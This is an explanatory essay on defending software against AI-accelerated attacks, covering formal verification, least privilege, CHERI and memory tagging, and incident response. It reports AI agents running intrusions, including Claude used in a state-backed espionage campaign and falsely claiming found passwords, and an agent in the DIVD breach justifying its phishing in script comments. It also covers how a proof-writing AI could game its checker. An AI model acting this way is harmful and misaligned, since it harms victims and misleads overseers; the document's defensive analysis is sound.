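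Writing the C code for the seL4 kernel took about two person-months, after two person-years of design. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods. Klein and colleagues thought that a similar kernel would need only six person-years. Heiser (2009), one of the project's leaders, put the cost at $6 million, compared with $87 million for a demanding conventional security certification. The $87 million is only an estimate, based on a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code.

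Verification of the C code revealed 144 defects, in addition to 16 that students using the kernel and engineers adapting it to another processor had found before that work began in earnest. The earlier stage of the proof had led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the middle version, and roughly half of these changes concerned errors in the design or algorithms.

seL4 now has between 10,000 and 12,000 lines, according to Heiser (2026). On 64-bit Arm processors, seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports, the proofs now also show that one program cannot interfere with another or learn its data without permission. The foundation still finds and fixes security flaws in parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover.

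### The helicopter test

DARPA tested this kind of software on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2011 to 2016. Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, described the results in *The Great Security Update*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The aircraft were a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing military helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. A red team broke into both before their software was changed. Fisher says that six weeks' worth of knowledge was enough, and that Boeing's engineers were surprised that the team got into the helicopter.

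Researchers then used seL4 to divide the helicopter's software into partitions. They separated the camera from the mission computer, which communicates with the ground, and from the flight computer. They also wrote a formal grammar for messages from the ground station instead of hand-writing the code that reads them. Using a model of the whole system, they proved that messages from the ground could reach the mission computer only if they were authenticated and encrypted.

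The red team followed the work throughout the programme, so it knew the design well. It was also allowed to put any code it liked in the camera's partition, an advantage few real attackers have. At the end of the second phase, it attacked the helicopter on the ground. At the end of the third, it tried to disrupt the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board. It repeatedly crashed the camera's partition, but the rest of the system restarted the partition each time. The team could not affect anything else. The pilots could not tell that they were flying the modified version. Several years later, hackers at the DEF CON security conference tried to break into the quadcopter and also failed.

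Much of this success came from isolation. The camera's partition contained hostile code and kept failing, but the flight was safe because engineers had worked out that the helicopter could fly without the camera and had isolated that partition. The proofs gave them good reason to trust the isolation. On an ordinary kernel, a single flaw might have let the red team out of the partition.

It is hard to say how much the proofs added to the helicopter's security. The red team attacked the original helicopter and the rebuilt one, but Fisher mentions no test of the same partitions on an unverified kernel. She does not regard the rebuilt helicopter as impossible to attack, but thinks an attacker would probably have to go through the hardware.

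### What AI has proved so far

Kleppmann calculates that seL4 needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of C. At that rate, proofs would cost most software companies more than bugs do, partly because their customers bear much of the cost of bugs. AI could change this, and there is now some evidence that it has begun to.

Results were still poor in mid-2025. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small problems that each require a model to write a specification and then a program with a proof. All the methods that the benchmark's creators tried struggled to complete both steps.

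*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a system that did much better on a different task. A language model proposes the next step of a proof, and older proof tools repair rejected steps and finish the easier parts. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from the seL4 kernel. That is a high rate for a real kernel, but people had already stated the theorems, which is a large part of the work. The seL4 proofs have also been public since 2014, so the language model may have seen some of them in training.

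In a more open-ended project, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library, from C to Lean without human help. According to Lean FRO, the new version passed the library's tests, and the AI proved a theorem about it. Without the technical details, the theorem is:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

The equation holds for any data up to a chosen size limit, at every compression level, which no amount of testing could establish. But it does not show that the program compresses anything, since a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it. Nor does it cover damaged or forged compressed files, which are what an attacker would send.

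The clearest measure of time saved comes from Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, who verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. The checker enforces rules about references, much as Rust's compiler does. The work came to 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Anthropic's Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new ideas.

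Companies are also using Lean on code they need anyway. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates the safe Rust code into Lean for verification. Son Ho, who works on the project, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Some of that speed may be due to better conventional tools. Lean FRO attributes about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software to unsafe Rust, and a team at Google is building a tool to verify such code. Programmers normally explain in a comment why an unsafe block is safe, but with this tool they can write the explanation as a specification for an AI agent to prove. If this works widely, it would help verify the code that Rust's compiler cannot check.

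Signal Shot is a far more ambitious project, announced in April 2026 by Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO. It aims to verify both the protocol that encrypts Signal's messages and the Rust code that implements it. Lean's creator says in the talk *Lean* that over 100 million people rely on Signal (de Moura, 2026). According to slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation (2026), participants will prove that the protocol is secure against a mathematical model of an attacker, and separately verify individual Rust functions. They will then connect the two, so that the theorems about the protocol apply to the code. After that, they will verify how Signal manages sessions and combines its protocols.

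Proving software correct is still mostly a plan. The company Cryspen has proved properties of some of Signal's newest code, but wrote in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that verifying the full codebase was still some distance away. Better AI may not be enough, because Lean's standard tools slow down disproportionately as programs grow. Verifying something as large as Signal with them would take too long, so Lean FRO has had to build a new framework.

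### How far proof might spread

Kleppmann expects AI to write proofs without expert guidance within a few years. People could then stop reading AI-written code, just as programmers today do not read the machine code a compiler produces. He thinks the remaining obstacle will be cultural, because engineers will be slow to realize that verification has become practical.

The computer scientist Adam Chlipala goes further in *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time*. He expects code to become a disposable by-product of formal specifications. When somebody discovers a new kind of attack, a company would add a requirement to its specification and regenerate all its software. To explain how good the specification would have to be, he imagines a government that hires two rival contractors. One writes the specification, and the other may deliver any program that meets it, however unhelpful. He thinks the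 specification has to be in formal logic because English is too ambiguous, even in the structured templates that some AI coding tools use.

Galois, a formal verification company, argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that software should be verified because patching bugs is not enough. It notes that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month. Attackers can use similar models, and they need only one bug that Mozilla missed, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs. Galois has an interest in this conclusion, but it concedes that current tools are fragmented and hard to use on a large scale. It proposes verifying critical components first, such as those that isolate memory or control access.

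Fisher and Cook have a similar priority. Fisher compares today's software to a house with every door and window wide open. She says the aim should be to close and lock them, since a house nobody could break into would be useless to an owner who lost the keys. Amazon has worked this way for years. It has proved the correctness of the program that decides whether to allow a customer's request. That program runs more than a billion times per second. Cook's forecast goes much further than this record, since he said yes when the interviewer asked whether the next generation of AI models would be superhuman at writing secure code at the first attempt. Fisher thinks an all-out effort could fairly soon make software vulnerabilities so rare that almost all the rest would come from hardware and people, but she doubts that society is motivated enough to make that effort.

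Based on the results so far, proofs look likely to become cheaper, as all these sources predict. The results offer much less support for the idea of regenerating whole applications, because nearly all the proved software is small or does one well-defined job. Signal Shot will be a better test of that idea.

### Where the specifications would come from

Cook calls specification by far the hardest part. Many organizations must follow a rule that all data at rest is encrypted, but it is unclear what counts as encryption, or whether data is at rest if it travels endlessly around a network and never reaches a disk. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on AI-written software, describes a similar loss of detail when people put their intentions into English and a model turns the English into code.

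Klein and colleagues accept the cynic's remark that a proof may only show that a program has the same bugs as its specification. They reply that seL4's specification is a third the size of its C code and uses simpler concepts, which makes it easier to reason about. Many security properties are simpler still. Drexler observes that practically everyone wants a program not to crash, hang or let intruders tamper with it, so these requirements need little discussion. A reader commenting on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay about how charities could pay for this work, gives the example of a sandbox, a closed area for untrusted programs. Someone who could not specify the whole of Linux could still easily state the rule that no program inside the sandbox may write to a file outside it.

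Existing software is harder to prove correct because most of it has no formal specification. According to the essay, much of what a program should do is recorded only in old emails, bug reports and the habits of its users, so an AI may not be able to tell a feature from a mistake. One solution is to treat the old program as the specification, as the ForCLift project does for translations from C to Rust. Cook considers this one of the easier tasks in verification, but it would also preserve the old program's bugs.

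In reply to the essay, Chlipala argued that old specifications will not matter much in the long term. Engineers replacing one piece of control software in an old nuclear plant might never recover the software's original requirements, so he would have AI redesign the whole plant around the simpler goal of producing electricity safely. This would not help a hospital that has to keep its current records system running this year.

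### Keeping proofs up to date

When requirements change, the code and the proof have to change too. Cook says that even renaming a variable can turn an automatic proof that took three seconds into one that takes 400 seconds or never finishes. Larger changes may need new funding. When seL4's developers added support for running critical and less critical tasks together, the proof was delayed. In *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, the seL4 Foundation was still looking for funds to complete it, with about 500 C functions to cover. The proof is now finished for one type of processor, but the developers still have to adapt it to another.

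Chlipala proposes changing the specification and letting software regenerate everything else, but the tools for this do not exist yet. Repairing proofs is a more immediate use for AI, and was one of the jobs Claude did for Sergey. Signal already has a modest version of the process. Its proofs run automatically whenever engineers change the code, and Cryspen reports that they raise an error if the change breaks a property that should always hold. These proofs cover only the core of one new component, but Signal's own engineers can maintain them as part of their normal work.

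### How much autonomy proof-writing needs

Writing a proof fits the definition of a bounded service well. A person chooses the program and the theorem, and the AI works until the checker accepts its proof or the budget runs out. It needs no approval to write and discard thousands of attempts, because a failed proof does no damage. It may set sub-goals, such as proving a smaller theorem first, but these are only steps toward the theorem it was given.

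An AI that writes proofs must not be able to change the theorem or add assumptions, because it could then prove an easier theorem or assume the conclusion. The tool that the seL4 team used lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, and the team was not finished until it had removed every "sorry". The checker therefore has to run outside the AI's control, on a theorem set by a person, and reject any gaps or unapproved assumptions. If an AI also drafts the specification, a person has to understand it well enough to approve it, because the checker cannot establish whether the specification describes what people wanted.

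Maintaining proofs does not require a standing agent either. Each change to the code can start a new job with its own budget. If the AI cannot repair the proof in time, the engineers can keep using the version they have already proved.

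## Limiting what an intruder can reach

On DARPA's helicopter, the red team controlled the camera's partition and still could not affect the flight. Few organizations can run all their software on a formally verified kernel, but any organization can likewise assume that an intruder will get in somewhere and arrange its systems so that the intruder can reach very little.

A barrier limits what a program may do. It works the same way whether an attacker took over the program through an old flaw or an unknown one, so this defence does not depend on finding flaws before attackers do. The hospital also decided what the program may do months before the attack, when it had time to get it right, so no person or AI has to recognize the intruder and choose a response on Friday night.

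Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, made a similar case at a conference in Dublin (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). He advised organizations to assume that some exploits will work and to prepare for what follows. His recommendations included giving every AI agent and access token only the permissions it needs, and blocking unapproved programs.

### Least privilege in programs, networks and passwords

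Least privilege dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder included it in a short list of design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their other principles include requiring two keys for sensitive actions and minimizing mechanisms that many users share.

The hospital's file-transfer program only needs to receive messages from clinics and save scans in one folder. A process sandbox limits the program to those tasks by having the operating system refuse every other request, such as opening a password file or starting another program. Intruders who take over the program get only its permissions. To escape, they need a flaw in the sandbox or the operating system, and a strict sandbox leaves them fewer parts of the operating system to attack.

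Network segmentation applies the same principle to machines. Firewalls divide the network into segments and allow only the connections on a list. The file-transfer server can send scans to the imaging archive, but it does not need to contact the payroll computers, so the firewall blocks any attempt.

The maintenance password in the example worked on servers all over the building and would have kept working for years. With short-lived credentials, a technician signs in and receives a credential that works on one server and expires after an hour. An intruder who copies it at eleven on Friday cannot use it on Saturday. Short-lived credentials help less if the intruder still controls the technician's computer and can take each new credential as it arrives.

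### Object capabilities

On most computers, a program runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. When the program names a file to open, the operating system checks whether that user may open it. A text editor that needs only one file can therefore open every file its user can.

Separating the name from the permission can lead a program to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose the hospital has a program that converts scans for any clerk, saves each result where the clerk chooses, and records each job in a billing file. A dishonest clerk who has no access to the billing file gives that file's name as the place to save. The program does have access, so the operating system allows the request, and the converted scan replaces the billing records. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy.

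An object capability combines the name and the permission in one reference that nobody can forge. The clerk can give the converter a capability for the output file, but not one for the billing file, because the clerk has none. A program can pass on only the capabilities it holds, or weaker versions of them, such as one that allows reading but not writing. An engineer can therefore work out what an intruder could reach through a compromised program by tracing the capabilities it holds and those it could obtain from other programs.

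The computer scientist Mark Miller is a prominent advocate of this design. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that most of the techniques needed for largely secure systems have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, and would be adequate if society could rebuild its computing on them. The obstacle is that trillions of dollars' worth of existing software is built on foundations nobody can secure. Small companies have little reason to rebuild because attackers prefer bigger targets, and large companies can afford to manage their insecurity without fixing it. The paper predicts that even a disastrous breach would mostly increase spending on established practices, because untried ones look risky in an emergency.

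The paper proposes letting the new system grow inside the old one until it can replace it. It compares this to building codes that require owners to reinforce a building against earthquakes whenever they renovate. Nobody has rebuilt computing on that scale, so it is hard to test whether capabilities would be adequate. The paper's explanation for slow adoption has held up well. CHERI, one of the candidates it named, is only now becoming a product.

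### How CHERI checks each use of memory

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) turns every pointer in a program into a capability. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International started the project about 15 years ago, according to LWN.

An ordinary pointer is only an address, usually a 64-bit number, and a program can change it to any other number. OSnews' *CheriBSD* quotes Brooks Davis, one of CHERI's developers, who describes a CHERI pointer as having 128 bits, half for the address and half for bounds and permissions. The bounds set the range of memory the pointer may reach, and the permissions set what the program may do there. Each CHERI pointer also has a validity tag, which the hardware stores separately so that programs cannot edit it.

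The clinic's name in the file-transfer program shows how these parts work together:

1. The program reserves boxes 1 to 8 and receives a pointer with those bounds, permission to read and write, and a valid tag.
2. Each time the program uses the pointer, the processor checks the tag, the permission and the bounds.
3. When a nine-character name arrives, the first eight writes succeed. The ninth is out of bounds, so the processor stops the program before box 9 changes.
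4. The program may make a narrower pointer, for example one that can only read boxes 1 to 4, and give it to a less trusted part of the program. If that part tries to widen the bounds, the processor clears the tag.
5. If an attacker manages to write ordinary data over a stored pointer, the processor clears the tag as well. What remains is a number that cannot reach any memory.

A program can therefore reduce a pointer's authority but never increase it. Engineers can also use this restriction to divide a program into compartments, by giving each part pointers only to the memory it needs. The draft CHERI specification for RISC-V, an open processor standard, lists much faster compartments as a design goal. The CHERI Alliance's *AI has compressed the attack timeline* argues that dividing programs with software alone is often too slow and too weak, although the alliance exists to promote CHERI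 hardware.

A mistake in CHERI's design would be serious because every chip based on the design would have the same flaw, and a patch probably could not fix it. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, describes how a team used machine-checked proofs to confirm CHERI's most important security properties before manufacture.

Bounds do not prevent use-after-free errors, because a pointer to freed memory still has valid bounds after that memory is given to another task. CHERI systems need an additional mechanism to cancel such pointers. CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices, has one built in.

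### Apple's memory tags

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a different hardware protection of the same name (MIE), which the company introduced in 2025. MIE gives each reserved piece of memory a secret tag, and a pointer must carry the matching tag to access that memory. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, so an overflow from one into the next fails. When the program frees a piece and another task reserves it, the tag changes, so an old pointer fails too. In both cases the program crashes and the system logs the event.

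Apple uses Arm's standard, which gives each tag four bits and therefore only 16 possible values, so a blind guess has a one in 16 chance of being right. An attacker who can learn a tag does not need to guess, so Apple put a lot of work into keeping tags secret, including from attacks that infer them from tiny differences in a processor's timing. Researchers have used such attacks to bypass memory tagging on Google's Pixel phones. MIE also cannot detect an overflow that stays inside one piece of memory, since the whole piece has one tag, but Apple considers such flaws extremely rare.

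### What the hardware costs, and what is on sale

CHERI doubles the size of every pointer, which adds little memory to a program that mostly stores images but more to one that stores millions of small linked records. The security firm 8kSec's blog post *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive* puts MIE's memory overhead at about 3%. That is plausible, since a four-bit tag for every 16 bytes adds 3.1%.

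The same post says that MIE has no effect on speed, but Apple calls the effect minimal. Apple says that checking tags takes time and that it devoted an extraordinary amount of chip area, processor speed and memory to security. To reduce the checking, it keeps different types of data in separate areas of memory and uses tags only for smaller pieces within each area. The RISC-V specification for CHERI lists low overhead as a design goal, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

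iPhone owners do not have to do anything to use MIE, but CHERI requires more work. LWN explains that old programs run on CHERI unchanged but without its protection. To get it, developers have to recompile a program and correct any code that treats pointers as plain numbers. CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI, already offers about 10,000 software packages in memory-safe form, including a complete desktop, so porting is clearly practical for a lot of C and C++ code. However, OSnews warns that most of CheriBSD's optional modules, including firewalls, do not work. Porting is still likely to cost much less than a rewrite. In the talk *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Microsoft engineers Joly and Amar gave the cost of rewriting everything as a reason to consider hardware protection.

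MIE protects the kernel and more than 70 other system processes on every iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, and Apple also includes it in the latest MacBooks. CHERI is much less widely available. Arm's Morello processor reached industry partners in January 2022, but only as a limited run of demonstration boards (Microsoft, 2022). The first CHERI chips for sale are likely to be ICENI microcontrollers, small processors for embedded devices, from the British company SCI Semiconductor. CHERIoT (2025) expected mass production to begin in 2026. The first batch had arrived from the factory by March, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), whose author co-founded SCI Semiconductor. By September the company had orders worth over £2 million (Tech.eu, *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips*, 2026). In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still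 described it as developing the chips. OpenTitan (2026), a project that designs open-source security chips, plans to offer CHERI as an option in its next chip.

Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024), who include some of CHERI's developers, suggested that CHERI might be the fastest path to widely deployed memory safety. So far, Apple's weaker protection has reached customers faster. The hospital could give its doctors phones with memory tags today, and might be able to buy an infusion pump with a CHERI chip in a few years. But no manufacturer has announced a CHERI processor that the hospital could use in its servers.

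### Tests on old flaws and new attackers

Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020), in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, reviewed all the memory-safety vulnerabilities that Microsoft received in 2019. From a theoretical assessment of each flaw, they estimated that CHERI, combined with other protections, would reliably have stopped at least two thirds of them. They also attacked a CHERI system running on an emulator and built several exploits. They concluded that CHERI was excellent against overflows but needed more work on use-after-free and on errors where a program mistakes one type of data for another.

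In their 2018 paper *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser examined critical flaws in Linux, whose kernel runs most of its services with unlimited access to the machine. They asked what each flaw would have allowed if a microkernel had kept those services in separate compartments. They judged that almost all the flaws would no longer have been critical, and that a verified microkernel such as seL4 would have eliminated 40% of them completely. These judgements were also not tested in practice, and Heiser helped to create seL4.

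Apple's own team of attackers tested MIE from 2020 to 2025. They tried to rebuild real spyware attacks, including some that had cost millions of dollars to develop, on devices protected by MIE. They could not rebuild any of them, even when they replaced the bugs MIE had blocked with new ones. This test is more demanding than a review of past flaws, but Apple ran it on its own product and before the strongest AI models were available.

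An outside team at the security company Calif used Claude Mythos Preview to help find two bugs in macOS on 25 April 2026. By 1 May, only six days later, they had an exploit that gave an ordinary account full control of an M5 Mac, even though MIE, which took five years to build, was switched on throughout. Calif says that the model found the bugs quickly because they were of familiar kinds, but that getting past a new protection like MIE still took human expertise. 9to5Mac's *Calif team details how Anthropic Mythos helped build a working macOS exploit* (2026) notes that Apple has concentrated most of its MIE work on phones, so the result may not carry over to an iPhone. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) reports that Apple had fixed the flaws by July.

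CHERI has had a smaller test of this kind. Davis (2026), in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, describes a flaw that gave attackers complete control of a FreeBSD server over the network. A Cambridge researcher reproduced the first step of the attack on CheriBSD, which contains the same faulty code, and the processor stopped it before any memory changed. The kernel then crashed, so an attacker could still force the server to restart, which Davis reasonably prefers to losing control of it. Calif had tried to find a way around MIE, but nobody in this test tried to find one around CHERI, so the two results do not show which protection would last longer against a determined attacker.

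### What repeated attempts do to a barrier

Suppose an intruder controls one machine in a network of 1,000, where every machine can connect to every other and the same weakness works on all of them. The intruder can take all 1,000. Now suppose the owner divides the network into 20 segments of 50. The intruder takes the whole of the first segment and has a 10% chance of crossing into each of the other 19. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such intrusions, is:

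50 + (19 × 50 × 0.10) = 145 machines

An intruder who fails can try again. If the tries are independent, the chance of crossing into a given segment within n tries is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Tries at each segment | Chance of crossing into it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 145 machines |
| 3 | 27% | 307 machines |
| 10 | 65% | 669 machines |
| 30 | 96% | 960 machines |

The real loss could grow faster, because the calculation ignores attacks launched from newly captured segments.

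These barriers slow an intruder down, which helps most if defenders use the extra time to respond. If a round of tries takes an hour, a team that removes the intruder after three hours saves 362 machines compared with a team that takes ten. Slow responses are common enough to be a concern. In September 2026, AI agents carried out much of an attack on the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure. According to Symantec's analysis, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, detection took 19 minutes, but the response began only after 19 hours and containment took another nine. In 28 hours, the imaginary intruder would take about 950 machines even on a divided network, so the division would save only 50.

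AI also makes it easier to retry a failed attack. The UK AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. *The 'Mythos Moment'*, a newsletter essay by profserious, reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. At that rate, five attempts on a similar network would have an 83% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

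But tries are not always independent. Suppose the 10% is the chance that someone left a gap in a firewall's rules. One thorough try will find the gap if it exists, so the expected loss stays at 145 however often the intruder repeats it. The chance of getting through rises only if the intruder tries something new each time, such as exploiting another flaw, making another guess or deceiving another employee.

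Some defences weaken when an intruder keeps trying. Someone who makes ten independent guesses at a memory tag would have a 48% chance of getting at least one right, though each wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a record. A sandbox on a large operating system becomes less secure as attackers find new flaws in that system. A person who reviews access requests may approve the tenth after refusing the first nine.

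CHERI's bounds check does not weaken in this way. The processor blocks the millionth write to box 9 just as it blocked the first, as long as the chip is correct and the program set the right bounds. The isolation that seL4 provides is equally stable within the assumptions of its proof. If no cable or radio link joins the hospital's radiotherapy machine to the office network, messages from the office cannot reach it, however many are sent. Long random keys are also safe in practice, because there are too many to guess. A defender who cannot watch the network at night should rely most on these barriers.

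### Where barriers fail

Segments often depend on the same services. In the hospital, one machine manages staff accounts and another holds the backups, and every department needs access to both. If an intruder has a 10% chance of taking over the account server in the example network, and with it all 20 segments, the expected loss after one try rises from 145 machines to about 230. Security software can create the same problem. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, because so many organizations had given one product deep access to their machines. An attacker who controlled such an update could do far more damage. Saltzer and Schroeder advise sharing as little as possible, but a hospital with a separate account system for every ward would be very hard to run.

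Barriers also let through an intruder who uses someone else's permissions. A records clerk has to open patient files, so an intruder with the clerk's stolen password can open them too. Requiring a second person's approval for large exports would stop someone from copying 300,000 records at once, though not from reading a few each day. Peterson and colleagues accept that limits on what an agent may do will fail to prevent some harm, especially when the agent gains from misbehaving. They would combine those limits with inspection, incentives and monitoring, so that each covers some of the others' weaknesses.

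Permissions tend to accumulate over time. A nurse moves from surgery to outpatients and keeps access to both. A technician opens a connection between two segments during a breakdown and forgets to close it. Excess permissions persist because people rarely notice the ones they no longer use, though they quickly report any they need and lack. After five years, a network designed with 20 segments may have only four or five that are still separate.

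### How much autonomy barriers need

Once a barrier is in place, enforcing it takes no judgement. Like the isolation tool the hospital might buy, a CHERI processor runs continuously and can stop a program without human approval, but it only applies rules that people set in advance. A firewall applies its list of connections in the same way.

Deciding what belongs on the list is harder, and AI could do much of that work as a bounded service. The hospital might give it three months of connection records and ask which permissions nobody has used. The AI would propose a shorter list, test it on a copy of the network and stop. It could set sub-goals within that review, such as finding out which program makes an odd connection every Sunday. Staff would approve the changes, because a connection that looks unnecessary may be one the emergency generator uses twice a year. The hospital could repeat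 the review every few months to remove unused permissions that have built up.

The service needs to read records but not to change permissions. If it could change permissions, an intruder who took it over could open every segment at once.

Barriers delay an intruder, but defenders can use that time only if a person or a program notices the failed attempts on the night they happen. A quarterly review is far too slow for this.

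## The case for responding to intruders at machine speed

Safer code, proofs and barriers all leave some ways in, and many intruders do not need a software flaw. Over Security's *Attackers Went Agentic First* (2026) cites figures from the security company Mandiant, according to which 23% of break-ins to cloud systems began with a phone call, the most common way in. A typical caller persuades someone to reset the extra sign-in check on an account. Compilers and proof checkers cannot prevent this, because the software is working as intended.

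Good prevention also helps less when attacks are easier to launch. Suppose better code and barriers stop 99 of every 100 attacks on the hospital. If AI lets attackers try a hundred times as often, and vary what they try, as many attacks succeed as before the defences improved.

If some intruders will always get in, the damage depends on how much they can do before someone stops them. The argument for automated response is that AI lets intruders do in minutes what used to take days, so a defence that needs a person to act will often be too late.

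### From the first alarm to recovery

A response has six steps: collecting signals, detecting the intruder, deciding what to do, isolating the affected systems, evicting the intruder and restoring normal service.

Each of the hospital's computers records sign-ins, new programs and network connections. It sends copies of these records to a central store, so an intruder who takes over one machine cannot erase all the evidence. Detection software searches the records for anything that matches a known attack or is unusual for that account or machine, such as the use of the maintenance password at 11:20 on Friday.

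A person or program then has to decide whether the alarm is real, which is difficult because real attacks are rare. If the hospital's 2,000 computers produce a million records a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, the staff get 100 false alarms a day. They may see a real intruder only once in several months.

Isolation stops the intruders from spreading. The hospital can disconnect a server, suspend an account or block a connection, and can usually undo any of these within minutes if the alarm was false. Eviction is slower because the staff have to find every account and program the intruders left behind, replace any passwords the intruders may have copied and close the way they came in. If the staff miss one hidden program, the intruders can return. Finally, the hospital rebuilds its damaged machines from backups made before the break-in, which may take weeks.

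Response prevents serious harm only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to isolate < time the intruder needs to do serious harm

In the hospital example, the intruders needed most of a weekend, so a technician who investigated on Saturday morning could still have prevented much of the damage. If the intruders had needed only 20 minutes, a technician who took half an hour to reach a computer would have been too late, however skilled.

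### How fast intruders move

Some criminals break into networks and pass the access to another group, which steals or encrypts the data. The median time between the break-in and the hand-over was 22 seconds in 2025, according to Mandiant figures that Over Security cites. The hand-over was that quick because the first group had begun to prepare the second group's malicious software in advance, instead of looking for a buyer afterwards. The figure does not measure how fast the second group spread through the network or show that either group used AI. But defenders can no longer treat the first break-in as a minor problem and expect to have time before the more dangerous group arrives.

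An espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025 provides better evidence about AI. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code against about 30 organizations. The operators chose the targets, and Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

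People still made four to six important decisions in each campaign. They approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to spread further and the choice of data to take. Even GTG-1002, which worked very fast, therefore did not rely on an agent with open-ended goals. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

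CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers found a criminal who had used several AI agents to build and launch, in under six hours, a large operation to steal passwords and access keys. The agents fixed their own errors and kept changing their network addresses without waiting for a person. But Google, which owns Mandiant and sells security services, had not seen attackers automate the whole process of finding and exploiting zero-days against real targets.

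Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells defences against such attacks, studied a less successful AI-run campaign. It obtained the attacker's records because the AI agent had accidentally made them public. In a session in May 2026, the agent gave up on one type of target and picked a new one after comparing ten product families. It found about 25,000 possible targets in China, sampled roughly 100 and identified three with vulnerable versions. Unit 42 says the agent did in minutes what would have taken people hundreds of hours.

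None of the agent's attacks succeeded, because ordinary settings were enough to stop them. One product lacked a setting that the attack needed, and the other required a login. The same attacker, working by hand, stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 thinks the agent failed only narrowly, because targets with weaker settings would have been open to attack. That is probably right, but the agent never got inside a network, so the campaign is evidence of how fast AI can select targets but not of how fast it can spread inside one.

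In a UK AI Security Institute test, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. A full takeover requires 32 steps, starting with initial scouting, and the model completed 22 on average. However, the network had no live defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The test therefore shows that AI can carry out a long attack when nobody responds, but not how far the same model would get against a team that was watching, even a slow one.

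### The attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a mostly volunteer non-profit that looks for flaws in other people's systems and warns the owners. On 21 September 2026, an AI agent broke into its helpdesk server. According to the institute's account, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), the agent used two zero-days in Zammad, the helpdesk software, and had full control of the server within seconds. From there it reached other services and copied data.

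The institute called the attack "loud and very very messy". The agent chose each next action itself, and some of its choices were poor. At one point it spoiled its attempt to intercept network traffic by guessing passwords at the same time. It also wrote long comments in its scripts, which helped the investigators work out what it had done. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, the agent argued in some of these comments that its actions were acceptable and not really phishing. A human attacker would hardly bother to write that, so the institute took the comments as further evidence that an AI had run the attack.

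The intruder reached data including volunteers' DIVD email addresses and possibly other contact details, which criminals could use to impersonate them. The institute credited network segmentation and its response team with keeping the intruder out of the rest of its systems. It reported the break-in to the Dutch data protection authority and the national cyber security centre, and discussed its options with the police. It also told Zammad's developers about the flaws and began warning other users. At the end of September it was still finding signs of compromise and assumed more of its systems were affected until it could prove otherwise.

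Lahousse (2026) reports in *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* that the institute identified the attacker's software in November as ARTEX, a framework for running AI agents in attacks. The same software turned up in a Belgian incident. Identifying the software does not establish who used it, or whether a person or an AI discovered the zero-days.

Infosecurity Magazine says that the institute noticed suspicious activity on 24 September, but the institute's response team, DIVD CSIRT, dates the case to 22 September in its public register. On 24 September, the team published a blog post with nearly the same title as the case. The earlier date fits much better with Symantec's analysis of the institute's report, in which detection took only 19 minutes.

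### What caused each delay

The agent took control of the helpdesk server within seconds, so no response could have saved it, but prevention might have. The zero-day that let the agent in without a password could not be exploited in version 7 of Zammad, so the institute was probably running an older version. If so, upgrading to version 7 would have blocked this route even though nobody knew about the flaw.

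Detection in 19 minutes was fairly quick, but the agent's activity was conspicuous. A stealthier intruder might have gone unnoticed for weeks. Better records and detection software could shorten detection times, and neither needs the authority to change anything on the network.

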